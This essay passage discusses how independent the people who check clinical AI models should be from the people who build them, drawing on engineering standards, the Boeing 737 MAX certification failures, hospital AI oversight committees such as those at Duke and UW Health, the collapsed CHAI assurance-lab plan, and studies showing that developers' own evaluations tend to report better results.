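IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, defines independence in a way that deals with this. The standard covers verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and does what its users need. An independent checker under the standard has three kinds of independence from the developers.

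Technical independence is the part of the definition that deals with confirming tests. It means that the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem and how the system is supposed to solve it. They use their own tools where they can, because a shared tool might hide the same error from both teams. For the wrist model, the evaluators would decide for themselves which patients the test set should include before seeing the fellow's list.

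Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to a separate organisation from the project's developers and managers. They choose which parts to examine, how and when, and they can report their findings without the developers' approval. In a hospital, this would rule out an evaluator whose supervisor leads the AI project.

Financial independence means the developers don't control the budget for checking. Otherwise, developers running late could cut tests to save money, or make the evaluator's next contract depend on a favorable report.

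An evaluator can easily have one kind of independence without the others. A consultant hired by a vendor to test its product may have complete technical independence but no financial independence. The pathology fellow who tests a company's lymph node software has technical independence from the company, and managerial independence if the hospital rather than the company controls the work. But the fellow would still be under some pressure if the hospital had already promised to buy the software.

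IEEE 1012 also describes weaker arrangements and how each reduces independence. In one, the checkers work closely enough with the developers to give rapid feedback, but they lose some technical independence because they begin to see the system as the developers do. In another, the developer's own organisation does the checking, preferably with staff who did not build the system, and this compromises all three kinds of independence. Projects often accept these arrangements because they are cheaper and quicker, but systems whose failure could kill people generally need fully independent checking.

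### Matching independence to the hazard

Requiring a separate organisation to check every calculator a doctor writes would be wasteful. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous machinery and industrial processes, requires more independence in checking when a failure could do more harm. This requirement applies to the functional safety assessment, an overall judgement of whether the system is safe enough. The builders still run their own tests, which the assessor examines along with everything else.

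The standard distinguishes between an independent person, who had no direct responsibility for the work, an independent department, and an independent organisation, which has separate management and resources. In the two middle rows of this table, the assessor should come from the more independent body if the design or technology is new, the system is complex, or the builders have little experience of similar systems.

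| Worst consequence of a failure | Minimum independence of the assessor | The scaphoid model |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | Independent person | |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person or independent department | Here, probably needing a department |
| Several deaths | Independent department or independent organisation | |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation | |

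An untreated scaphoid fracture may fail to heal and leave the patient with a stiff, arthritic wrist, which puts the model in the second row. Since machine learning is fairly new to most hospitals and this may be the fellow's first model, an independent department would be the better choice. A fellow who validates the model alone doesn't meet the lowest requirement on the scale, because even a system that could cause only minor injuries needs an assessor who didn't build it.

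The comparison is rough, since IEC 61508 was not written for diagnostic software. Its scale suits accidents such as explosions, where one failure hurts everyone at once, whereas a diagnostic model harms people one at a time. If fifty hospitals used the wrist model, many patients could end up with damaged wrists without any single event that looked like a disaster. A hospital that adapted the scale would probably need to consider both the number of patients exposed and the worst injury to any one of them.

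### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known failure of independent checking in engineering involved the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing gave the plane larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could automatically push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings set it off repeatedly on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

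The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing's employees had done much of the work. American law lets the FAA delegate certification tasks to a manufacturer, whose staff then act on the regulator's behalf. The FAA once appointed individual engineers at Boeing and dealt with them directly. Under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed them. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Some of these employees were technically independent in IEEE 1012's terms, because they had not designed the parts they were checking, but Boeing paid them, promoted them and set their deadlines.

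In findings published in September 2020, the US House of Representatives' transport committee described the position of Boeing employees who represented the FAA as "conflicted representation". In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of these representatives knew about the test but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

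The committee also found Boeing minutes from 2013 that recorded a recommendation to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and more pilot training. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful at low speeds. In October 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it.

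Both sides of the argument about oversight can use that conclusion. The Boeing employees knew enough to question MCAS but were not independent, and the FAA's independent staff didn't know enough to question it. Making the FAA more independent would have achieved little unless someone also had a duty to tell it what had changed.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now approves the individuals who act for it inside a manufacturer and assigns its own advisers to them. Manufacturers face penalties for interfering with these individuals' work and must disclose safety-critical information. The FAA must also review the main assumptions behind a critical new design feature before delegating decisions about that feature. Congress kept delegation but tried to make the people who do the delegated work more independent of their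 managers.

It has only partly succeeded. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through employees' pay and the rankings that determine who loses their job in a downturn. Such financial ties are hard to remove while the checker works for the company.

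The FAA has since expanded delegation again. It renewed Boeing's authority for three years from June 2025. That September it began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual plane is fit to fly, for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks, so the regulator kept inspecting aircraft itself and could compare its findings with those of Boeing's staff. A hospital could monitor a model the same way, with the builder and an outsider reviewing its performance in alternate months.

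### What independence costs

Regulators delegate because most of the expertise is at the manufacturer. Boeing's engineers work on the aircraft every day, and an FAA engineer who last designed a flight control system ten years ago may not follow their work. The US Government Accountability Office has estimated that people outside the FAA perform more than 90% of its certification activities. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told a Senate committee that taking all of this work back would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Even with the money, the agency would have to hire many of those people from the manufacturers.

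Delegation also had a good record before the 737 MAX. The FAA and its predecessor relied on manufacturers' staff for decades, during which flying became much safer. A committee appointed by the US transport secretary reported in January 2020 that the system was sound and recommended improving it, not replacing it. This is a reasonable reading of the record. But many other things also made flying safer, and we can't tell from the record how many faults a more independent system would have caught.

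Auditors face a similar trade-off. They learn a company's business by working on it for years, but they may also come to trust its managers too much. Under the rules on long association in IESBA's code, the senior auditors of a public interest entity must rotate off after seven years. Each time, the firm gives up some knowledge of the client to get someone less familiar with it. An outside evaluator of clinical AI who works with one hospital for a long time will have the same problem.

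An outsider's lack of detailed knowledge matters more for some decisions than for others. Designing a good test of the wrist model takes such knowledge, but deciding whether a miss rate of 12% is acceptable takes mostly clinical judgement. Congress made a similar division for aircraft. The FAA reviews the assumptions behind a critical feature, which are a small part of the work, and leaves most of the routine calculations to the manufacturer. An outsider who can examine only a few things would probably do best to examine the assumptions that the builder never thought to question.

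### Whether independent checkers find more faults

NASA has tried to get both knowledge and independence by keeping a permanent staff of checkers. It set up its Independent Verification and Validation program in West Virginia in 1993, after reviews following the loss of the space shuttle Challenger called for more independent scrutiny. The program reports to the agency's safety office instead of individual mission managers, and most of its money comes from central funds. Its engineers examine the software for the missions where a failure would matter most, while the developers continue to run their own tests. Because the engineers move from one mission to the next, they become experts in spacecraft software without having built the software they check.

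That arrangement comes close to the position that builders may check any system but their own, except that the checkers do it full time. But it is hard to say how much this improves the software. The number of faults that independent checkers report is weak evidence by itself, because the developers might have found the same faults a month later.

Page, McGarry and Card (1984), in *A Practical Experience with Independent Verification and Validation*, compared two medium-sized flight dynamics projects at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center that used independent checkers with two similar earlier projects that did not. They found that independent checking neither helped the development process nor improved the software. Arthur, Gröner and colleagues (1999), however, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Independent Verification and Validation*, followed two teams that developed the same software,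 one with independent checkers and one without. They reported that the checkers helped their team detect faults earlier.

With so few projects, differences between the teams could easily explain either result. The Goddard developers were also experienced in their type of software, so there may have been fewer errors for anyone else to find. Independent checking is likely to help more where the builders are new to the work, as clinician-developers often are. Engineering standards call for independence with much more confidence than this evidence supports. The standards rest mainly on experience of accidents, and on the reasonable view that a check which sometimes adds nothing is still worth doing when a failure could kill people.

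A 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson shows one reason a second team may add less than expected. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program without consulting one another, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but in 1,255 cases two or more failed on the same input, far more often than if their faults had been unrelated. Some parts of the problem were difficult, and students working separately made mistakes in the same places.

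Clinical evaluators who took the same courses as the builder, read the same papers and use the same public datasets may share the builder's mistakes. Another fellow from the NHS programme could have no organisational tie to the scaphoid project and still leave out the patients in plaster casts, because the programme taught everyone to clean X-ray data that way. A radiographer or an emergency nurse, who sees those patients every day, might be more likely to ask why they were missing from the data.

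## The case for separating roles within hospitals

A hospital could let clinicians who develop AI review any system except those they helped build. This makes sense if skill in finding faults carries over from one system to another, and if the assumptions that hide a system's faults are mostly held by the people who built it. The hospital would then lose little of its experts' knowledge by assigning them to review other systems.

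A hospital that separated the roles would still lose some knowledge. A pathology fellow who took over the wrist model wouldn't know about the plaster cast rule unless somebody mentioned it, so the builder would have to stay available for questions.

Separating builders from reviewers requires deciding who counts as a builder. Whoever chose the training data clearly does. A radiologist who labelled 200 of the X-rays had less influence on the model but would be a poor judge of whether its labels are right. A project supervisor may have written no code but still approved every decision. A workable test is whether the person made or approved any of the choices that the review ought to question. The radiologist could then assess how emergency doctors use the model but not the quality of its labels, and the supervisor could not take part in the review.

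### Recusal, peer review and joint testing

The simplest way to apply the rule is recusal, in which a committee member takes no part in decisions about their own system. Other kinds of medical committees already do this. Duke University Health System (2024), in North Carolina, requires members of the board that approves research on human subjects to declare a conflict of interest before the board discusses a study, and to leave the room before it deliberates and votes. Conflicts include payments of $5,000 or more related to the research, a patent or licence, and any other reason a member feels unable to review the study independently.

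Japanese cancer specialists apply recusal to intellectual interests too. Under the rules in *Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2022 edited by the Japan esophageal society*, panel members who wrote a paper used as evidence for the guidelines may not vote at the conference that settles the recommendations, even if they have no financial interest. Members declare these conflicts themselves, which is less of a problem for authorship than for bias because anyone can look up who wrote a paper. A hospital can likewise look up who worked on a model.

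Recusal also works only if enough members have no stake. In *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network*, all but one of the authors declare equity in HeartAI, the company involved in developing and selling the system they describe. One of the four safeguards they list is oversight by a clinical governance committee that includes people without equity. This protection is modest because it doesn't specify how many members hold equity or whether those members vote.

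Even a strict recusal rule controls only who votes, not where the evidence comes from. If the fellow who built the scaphoid model leaves the room but the committee relies on the fellow's own tests, which left out patients in casts, nobody will have tested the model on those patients.

Peer review by another team can fix this if the reviewers gather some evidence of their own. The pathology fellow could draw a fresh sample of wrist X-rays from the emergency department's records before looking at the builder's test set. If the fresh sample contained forty X-rays with casts and the builder's set contained none, the fellow would discover the rule excluding casts, even though nobody had thought to mention it.

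In a lighter form of peer review, the reviewer checks the paperwork. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, publishes a checklist for this. The form in CHAI (2025) has a reporter, who describes the model and supplies evidence, and a separate reviewer, who assesses it. In the sample entry, the model predicts asthma attacks in children. Teams at the Mayo Clinic and outside consultants supplied the evidence, and the reviewer, who also works at Mayo, signed two days after the report's date. The entry is only an illustration, but it shows that a reviewer can be technically independent of the builders and still have the same employer.

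In joint testing, the builder and a critic agree on a written plan before either of them runs the model. For the wrist model, the plan would state which patients to include, what counts as a missed fracture and how many misses would be too many. The critic could add difficult cases, and the builder could object to a case only by explaining in writing why it lies outside the model's intended use. Psychologists who disagree about a theory sometimes run experiments this way and call it adversarial collaboration. Agreeing on the plan first makes it harder for the builder to explain away a bad result or for the critic to invent a stricter standard after a good one.

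Software can enforce part of such a plan. *AEGIS*, a paper of October 2026 on governing medical AI that changes over time, describes a system that compares each new version of a model with preset thresholds, then recommends approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. In a trial run with a sepsis model, one version received only conditional approval because of drift between sites, and another went to clinical review because it fell below a fixed reference level. Nobody could make these results more lenient by arguing. But if the builder alone chooses the thresholds, the builder is still reviewing their own work, only at an earlier stage.

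### When the hospital is both maker and user

A company usually makes a medical product and a hospital decides whether to use it, so the roles are already partly separate when a hospital buys a tool. A hospital that builds its own tool has to separate them itself, with only limited help from the law.

England has one clinical safety standard for organisations that make health software, DCB0129, and another for organisations that use it, DCB0160. Both require a log of hazards, a written case that the risks are acceptable, and a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in risk management. Appt Health's *Getting Clinical Safety in Primary Care Right* describes how a London primary care group carried out the DCB0160 process for a product that Appt Health supplies. The group hired its safety officer from another company, and in June 2026 the parties reviewed eleven hazards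 in a two-hour workshop, or about eleven minutes for each. The account comes from the firm that sells the software, but it shows that a small organisation can bring in a safety officer from outside both the supplier and its own staff.

A hospital that writes its own software has to meet both the manufacturer's standard and the user's. If the same officer signed both safety cases, they would be accepting, as a user, the arguments they had made as a manufacturer. The hospital could avoid this at little cost by appointing two officers or borrowing the second from a neighbouring hospital.

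European Union law is more lenient towards hospitals that build medical software for their own use than towards companies that sell it. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that influences treatment decisions usually needs an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has designated for the task. Article 5(5) exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself. The institution must still meet the relevant safety requirements, run a quality management system, review its experience with the device and explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. It may not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale. A hospital could therefore build a wrist model for its own patients without the outside approval that a company would need to sell the same model.

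The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider of an AI system, who develops it and puts it into service, from the deployer, who uses it. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality and keep technical documentation. Deployers must monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. A hospital that builds its own tool is both provider and deployer, and the Act does not require it to give the two jobs to different people. Many such tools may not count as high-risk anyway, because a medical device does so only if it needs a third-party assessment, and the exemption for devices made in-house removes that requirement. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2027 as the start date for the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028.

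A teaching hospital in Brussels shows how easily one institution can come to build, run and evaluate an AI system. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that runs on the hospital's own server and answers doctors' questions from patient records and medical literature. After a month's pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital made it available to everyone, and 1,028 people used it over the next five months. The team measured how often people used the assistant and for what, but not clinical outcomes, which would have required a controlled study. That was reasonable for a first deployment, but the people who built the system also decided what evidence to collect about it, and a reviewer from outside the project might have asked for more before the wider launch. Users also sent less feedback after the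 launch than during the pilot, so the hospital could rely less on them to report faults.

A 2016 US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a clinician's decision, must not analyse medical images, and must let the clinician review the basis of its advice instead of relying mainly on the advice itself. The exemption depends on what the software does, regardless of who made it. A hospital's wrist model would therefore be a device, while its risk score based on age and blood tests might not be. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its guidance on the exemption, for example for software that offers a single recommendation when only one makes clinical sense. The FDA also does not treat doctors as manufacturers if they make software solely for use in their own practice.

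Much hospital-made software gets no outside review. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes the risk scores that emergency departments use as "often locally developed and unregulated". *Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support*, a proposal from 2022, accepts that regulators could not examine every local tool without long delays. It suggests treating hospitals that adapt many tools for their own use differently from companies that sell a few products widely, and regulating the organisation instead of each tool. This would make the hospital's internal committee the main safeguard, so it matters who sits on that committee and whose evidence it sees.

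### Duke's oversight committee

Duke Health runs one of the best-known committees of this kind, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. Staff must register any electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. This includes machine learning models and simple scoring rules that doctors have agreed among themselves. By 2022 the programme was managing 52 models (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022, *A framework for the oversight and local deployment*).

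A new model goes through four phases, with checkpoints along the way:

1. During development, the team tests the model on past records. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* notes that this phase includes both internal and external validation.
2. In silent evaluation, the model runs on current patients but clinicians do not see its output.
3. Clinicians begin to use the model, and the team measures whether it helps.
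4. The model enters general use, and the team reports on its performance at intervals.

The team that wants to use a model does most of the validation. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* describes teams presenting their own models to an expert group that reviews, approves and manages them. A fast-track version of Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), still a draft in May of that year, lists evidence a team might present before clinicians start using a tool, including results from a small, representative group of patients, the likely effects of false alarms and missed cases, a monitoring plan, and criteria for withdrawing the tool.

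The first item on the list is a "recommendation and rationale to proceed", so a team arrives with a case for its model. Reviewers can challenge that case, and the silent phase gives them results the team could not have tuned the model to fit. But the team still decides how to run the small patient study and what counts as an error. If the scaphoid fellow worked at Duke, the committee would find the plaster cast rule only if a member asked about exclusions, or if patients in casts appeared during silent evaluation and somebody noticed how the model handled them.

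As of May 2025, Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* listed fourteen members. Subcommittees handled regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring. The chairs were the medical school's vice dean for data science and the health system's chief health information officer. Other members came from biostatistics, nursing, surgery, regulatory affairs and the university's legal office, and one was the associate dean for innovation. Several members held posts in clinical informatics or data science, where people often build models as well as assess them.

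Duke's description of the committee includes no rule on voting or requiring members to leave when their own model comes up. Such a rule would be easy to adopt, because Duke's research ethics board already has one and that board's executive director sits on the ABCDS committee. Without it, members could vote on models they built, though they may well step aside by custom.

Duke can also make money from the models it approves. Its innovation institute funds 8 to 12 projects a year, and inventors hold a share of Duke's internal returns, according to slides published by the California Telehealth Resource Center, or CTRC (2024). The readiness checkpoint includes a request for any final plans to commercialise a tool developed at Duke, so the committee at least knows where money is involved. But the evaluation programme operates under the office of Duke's chief data scientist, who also co-chairs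 the committee, according to Duke Health. A model's reviewers, though not on its team, therefore work for the institution that might sell it.

### UW Health's committee

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, began with a separate working group for each AI tool. Leaders then found that nobody could see all the tools together, so they added a central committee. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. Someone who wants to use a model fills in the basic part of an intake form and discusses the idea with the committee. If the committee sees merit in the idea, it sets up a subcommittee for that model, with clinicians, data scientists, information technology staff and anyone else the project needs. The subcommittee must complete the form before the committee approves the model.

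The subcommittee does most of the validation. It tests the model on UW Health's own patients, whether the model came from a vendor or the university, and clinicians compare the output with the right answers. Similar local checks exposed the weak performance of a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of hospital records software. The subcommittee also looks at results for different groups of patients and at practical measures such as how often the model raises an alarm. After launch, it keeps meeting to monitor the model, sometimes for years.

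By 2022 the system had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications. The decision not to deploy matters most here, because a committee that never rejects a model may only be a formality. The rejected model performed too poorly for clinical use. The retirements were different. One model predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. UW Health retired it when patient numbers rose and the hospital increased its regular staffing; nobody had found a fault in it. One rejection is some evidence that the committee can stop a project that is under way, but too little to estimate how many weak models it approves.

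The central committee includes a law professor and staff who work on equity, so its members are less uniformly technical than a typical project team. Liao and colleagues give no rule about voting or recusal. Frank Liao and Brian Patterson, two of the paper's four authors, had also co-written research on falls screening in the emergency department, one of the uses of AI that the committee oversees. People with a part in building tools therefore also wrote the account of how well the oversight works, though this doesn't show that they judged that tool themselves. Such overlap is probably common, since few others know enough to write such an account.

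A subcommittee that helps fit a model into a hospital's routine and then monitors it for years becomes attached to it, even if somebody else wrote the code. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that each tool have a named clinical owner and that a separate body approve the tool's uses, monitoring measures and update procedure before launch. UW Health could get close to this by having one subcommittee audit another's model every year or two.

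Neither Duke nor UW Health excludes builders from oversight, where they are useful because they can explain how a model works and recognise a weak test. According to the 2026 review *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, guidance from CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, emphasises governance teams drawn from several disciplines. A committee can include developers and still ask them to leave before it votes on their own models.

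### The dispute over assurance laboratories

CHAI tried to organise this sort of cross-checking between institutions across the United States. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), which its leaders published in the medical journal *JAMA*, argued that the country had no public mechanism for evaluating health AI objectively. CHAI proposed a network of about 30 laboratories, each with data from patients in its region. A company or hospital would submit a model, and the laboratory would test how accurate it was and whether it worked equally well for different groups.

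Institutions that build AI would have run many of these laboratories. Duke Health's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* listed Duke, the Mayo Clinic and Stanford as planned hosts. A source quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* said these three are among the most prolific developers of healthcare algorithms.

Supporters chose such hosts for practical reasons: the hosts had staff who knew how models fail and data from many patients, while the FDA lacked the people to test everything and rural hospitals could rarely check a vendor's claims. CHAI's chief executive, the physician Brian Anderson, told Healthcare Dive that independent entities test every new car and aeroplane. The history of the 737 MAX suggests that such testing is less independent than he implied.

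CHAI's safeguards against bias were not entirely clear. CHAI announced that its draft rules, based on an international standard for testing laboratories, required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers. Healthcare Dive described a stricter requirement, that laboratories show they had no conflicts. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) reports that Anderson also told reporters laboratories should have no "commercial entanglements" with the vendor whose model they were validating. At a CHAI meeting in October 2024, though, one participant pointed to manufacturing, where some laboratories validate products they have created themselves and make very detailed disclosures. Following that example would bring back self-review.

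The critics worried more that laboratories would be hard on other developers' models than that they would go easy on their own. Reader (2024) reported for Politico that start-ups and their investors objected within days of the announcement in March 2024. Republican members of Congress complained that Google and Microsoft, both CHAI members, might validate the products of smaller competitors. In late 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services, similarly said that nobody should feel compelled to submit work for "the analysis of their competitors" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Inside the AI healthcare coalition that the Trump admin hates*). Hospitals and companies at the 2024 meeting also feared that a laboratory inside a rival institution might learn their trade secrets.

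CHAI replied that its biggest members would not be validating small competitors' products, and that it had no regulatory power. The first point addresses the concern about Google better than the concern about hospitals, because a university hospital that sells its own sepsis model competes with every start-up that makes one. CHAI did lack regulatory power, but if enough hospitals had come to expect a laboratory's approval, a company would have found it very hard to sell a product without it.

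The laboratories never became a national network. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* dates the collapse to early 2025, months before O'Neill's attack. Anderson now calls the idea a misstep and says that hospitals turned out to want help monitoring tools after deployment more than testing them before purchase. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals had told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. The plan may therefore have failed for lack of demand, and its failure is weak evidence about whether builders can judge their rivals fairly. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* credited CHAI with two certified laboratories, which is hard to reconcile with Fierce Healthcare's account.

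In a smaller scheme that began in 2025, the medical schools of Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta supplied patient data to BeeKeeperAI, a company that tests different vendors' heart failure models on that data in a secure environment. This separates the model's builder from the owner of the data and from the tester. But Mount Sinai has invested in BeeKeeperAI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*. It therefore gains if vendors want to use the service, and vendors may prefer a lenient tester.

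In February 2026 CHAI told partner companies to stop describing themselves as certified by it. It has since turned to other kinds of help, such as a programme announced in July for public health agencies that want to evaluate and adopt generative AI (PYMNTS, *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI*, 2026). In December Anderson discussed state-run sandboxes, where developers can try out health AI under supervision, in an interview with Hughes (*CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, 2026). The American Heart Association is working with the data company Dandelion Health on a laboratory for cardiovascular models, which is close to CHAI's original idea but much narrower.

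### Small pools, favours and rivals

Separating roles takes at least two qualified people, and many hospitals have one or none. The NHS fellowship's third cohort had 30 fellows spread over ten regions. In a region with three fellows, excluding the builder leaves two possible reviewers. If the builder already reviews the work of one of them, and the hospital doesn't want two people reviewing each other, only one is left. That person may work in another specialty or be on leave.

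Swapping reviews is worth avoiding because each reviewer can punish the other. A fellow who fails a colleague's model in March may expect the same treatment in June, so both have a reason to be lenient and may be so without noticing. Assigning reviewers in a ring, where the first reviews the second, the second the third and the third the first, would prevent direct retaliation, but the reviewers might still be friends and would know that everyone in the ring wants their own project to succeed. Publishing each review alongside the model's later performance would help more, because reviewers would then have something to lose by approving a poor model.

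If no other clinician-developer is available, a hospital can divide the work between people who each have part of the expertise. A statistician from the local university could design the test of the wrist model, and a radiographer could check whether the sample resembled the patients who come in. The builder could answer their questions.

A rival team with a competing wrist model presents the opposite risk, because it would gain from a bad verdict. It would also search for faults eagerly and might find more than a friendly colleague would. A hospital can use the rival's findings without trusting its judgement, because other people can verify many of the faults. If the rival finds ten X-rays on which the model misses an obvious fracture, the hospital can run the model on them and ask an uninvolved radiologist to look at them. A claim that the model is "not ready for use" depends much more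 on the judgement of whoever makes it. So the rival could propose difficult cases, as the critic does in joint testing, while somebody with no competing product decides whether the model passes. *Hype vs Reality in the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Workflows* (Abd-Alrazaq, Solaiman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends third-party evaluation, along with strict declarations of interest in procurement and research.

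Cost is harder to deal with. Validation by a second team takes staff away from patients or other projects, and CHAI's members could not agree on who should pay for it. If the vendor pays, it may expect approval in return. A doctor at the 2024 meeting pointed out that if the hospital pays, the quality of the check depends on how rich the hospital is. Another participant guessed that American health systems together spend hundreds of millions of dollars evaluating the same technologies separately, each as well as it can afford.

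Some forms of separation take almost no effort, such as leaving the room before a vote or having a colleague draw the test sample. Hospitals could reserve full validation by a second team for tools that might seriously harm patients. They could also share the results. Under one proposal at the meeting, about ten large health systems would test products first and publish what they found. A rural hospital would then know how the wrist model had performed in a big city, but would still have to test it on its own patients, with its own X-ray machine.

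## Whether developers' own evaluations come out better, and why

Duke's committee judges a model largely on evidence from the team that wants to use it, and many other hospitals probably do the same. If such evidence tends to make the model look better than it is, a committee should discount it or ask somebody else to repeat the tests. Researchers in several fields have compared evaluations by a system's developers with evaluations by other people, and most have found that the developers report better results. This developer effect doesn't prove that developers are biased, because a system may work better when the people who know it best run it.

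### Trials of clinical decision support

The main evidence from medicine concerns clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians advice about a particular patient. Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, analysed 162 randomised trials that compared care with such a system to care without one. Some of these systems are very simple. One made an icon flash slowly on a family doctor's screen when a patient at risk of diabetes needed a blood test, and another gave intensive care nurses instructions for adjusting a patient's insulin.

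Roshanov and colleagues counted a system as effective if it significantly improved either what clinicians did or how their patients fared. The trial's main outcome had to improve, or at least half of them if it had several. By this standard, the systems were effective in 94 of the 162 trials (58%).

The team then chose six features that seemed most likely to separate effective systems from ineffective ones. One was whether a trial's authors had developed the system being tested. Among the 150 trials with enough data for the final analysis, the odds of success were 4.35 times as high when they had. The 95% confidence interval, which shows roughly how far chance could have shifted the estimate, runs from 1.66 to 11.44, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain. The estimate accounts for three other features linked to success or failure, such as whether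 doctors had to give a reason for overriding the system's advice.

The odds ratio of 4.35 compares developers' odds of success with outsiders' odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If outsiders succeed in 35% of their trials, their odds are 35 to 65, or about 0.54. Multiplying by 4.35 gives developers odds of 2.34, which is a success rate of 70%. Developers would then succeed twice as often as outsiders, not more than four times as often. Their success rate would be 47% with the lowest value in the confidence interval and 86% with the highest.

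An earlier review, *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance* (Garg, Adhikari and colleagues, 2005), found a wider gap across 100 trials, most of them randomised. The systems improved clinicians' performance in 74% of the trials whose authors had developed the software, but in only 28% of the others. Garg and colleagues had predicted a difference in this direction, rather than noticing it afterwards among many comparisons. But the later review doesn't independently confirm the result, because the two reviews have three authors in common and looked for the same kind of trial, so they must include many of the same trials published before late 2004. At most 28 of the 100 trials were by outsiders, since the other 72 had developers among their authors.

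Success in these reviews mostly meant that clinicians did more of what the software recommended. In the earlier review, only seven of the 52 trials that measured patients' health found an improvement. A developer who gets colleagues to order more of the right tests has achieved something, but may not have made patients healthier.

Counting successes also hides how much each system helped. A trial with more patients is more likely to reach statistical significance, even if the benefit is no larger. Developers who run bigger trials, or who measure the outcomes their system is most likely to change, will therefore have more successes without exaggerating their results. Roshanov and colleagues mention this possibility, and both practices are arguably just good trial design.

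Where developers work may also explain part of the gap. One records system, at a hospital in Indianapolis, accounts for 16 of the 162 trials. A hospital that was writing its own decision support software in the 1970s probably had enthusiastic leaders, good records and staff who were used to computers, and it might have done well with anyone's software. Roshanov and colleagues could not measure leadership, institutional support or staff training, so they could not separate the effect of having the developer run the trial from that of being in such a hospital.

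These trials are a poor match for the models that clinician-developers build today. The search ended in January 2010 and excluded image analysis, and only 21% of the systems were commercial products. Still, nothing about newer software suggests that developers now evaluate it more critically. Roshanov and colleagues concluded that developers' trials might overestimate the benefits and that third parties should validate the systems.

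### Risk scores and questionnaires

Tools that only make a prediction are easier to study, because researchers can compare the prediction with what happened without changing how anyone works. Psychiatrists and prison staff, for example, use standard instruments to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini, 2008) examined three of them. The correlation between people's scores and their later offending was .37 in studies by the instruments' authors and .28 in studies by independent researchers. Squaring the correlations shows that the scores accounted for about 14% of the variation in reoffending in the authors' studies and 8% in the others.

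The gap remained when Blair and colleagues left out the first validation study of each instrument. This matters because a tool usually performs best on the people whose records were used to build it, and its designers nearly always run that first study. No other feature of the studies or their samples made a significant difference.

The designers of two of the three instruments later reanalysed the evidence, adding unpublished studies and removing overlapping samples. They reported that accuracy was similar whoever had done the research, but they did not test the difference statistically. Developers and outsiders thus also disagreed about whether developers are lenient.

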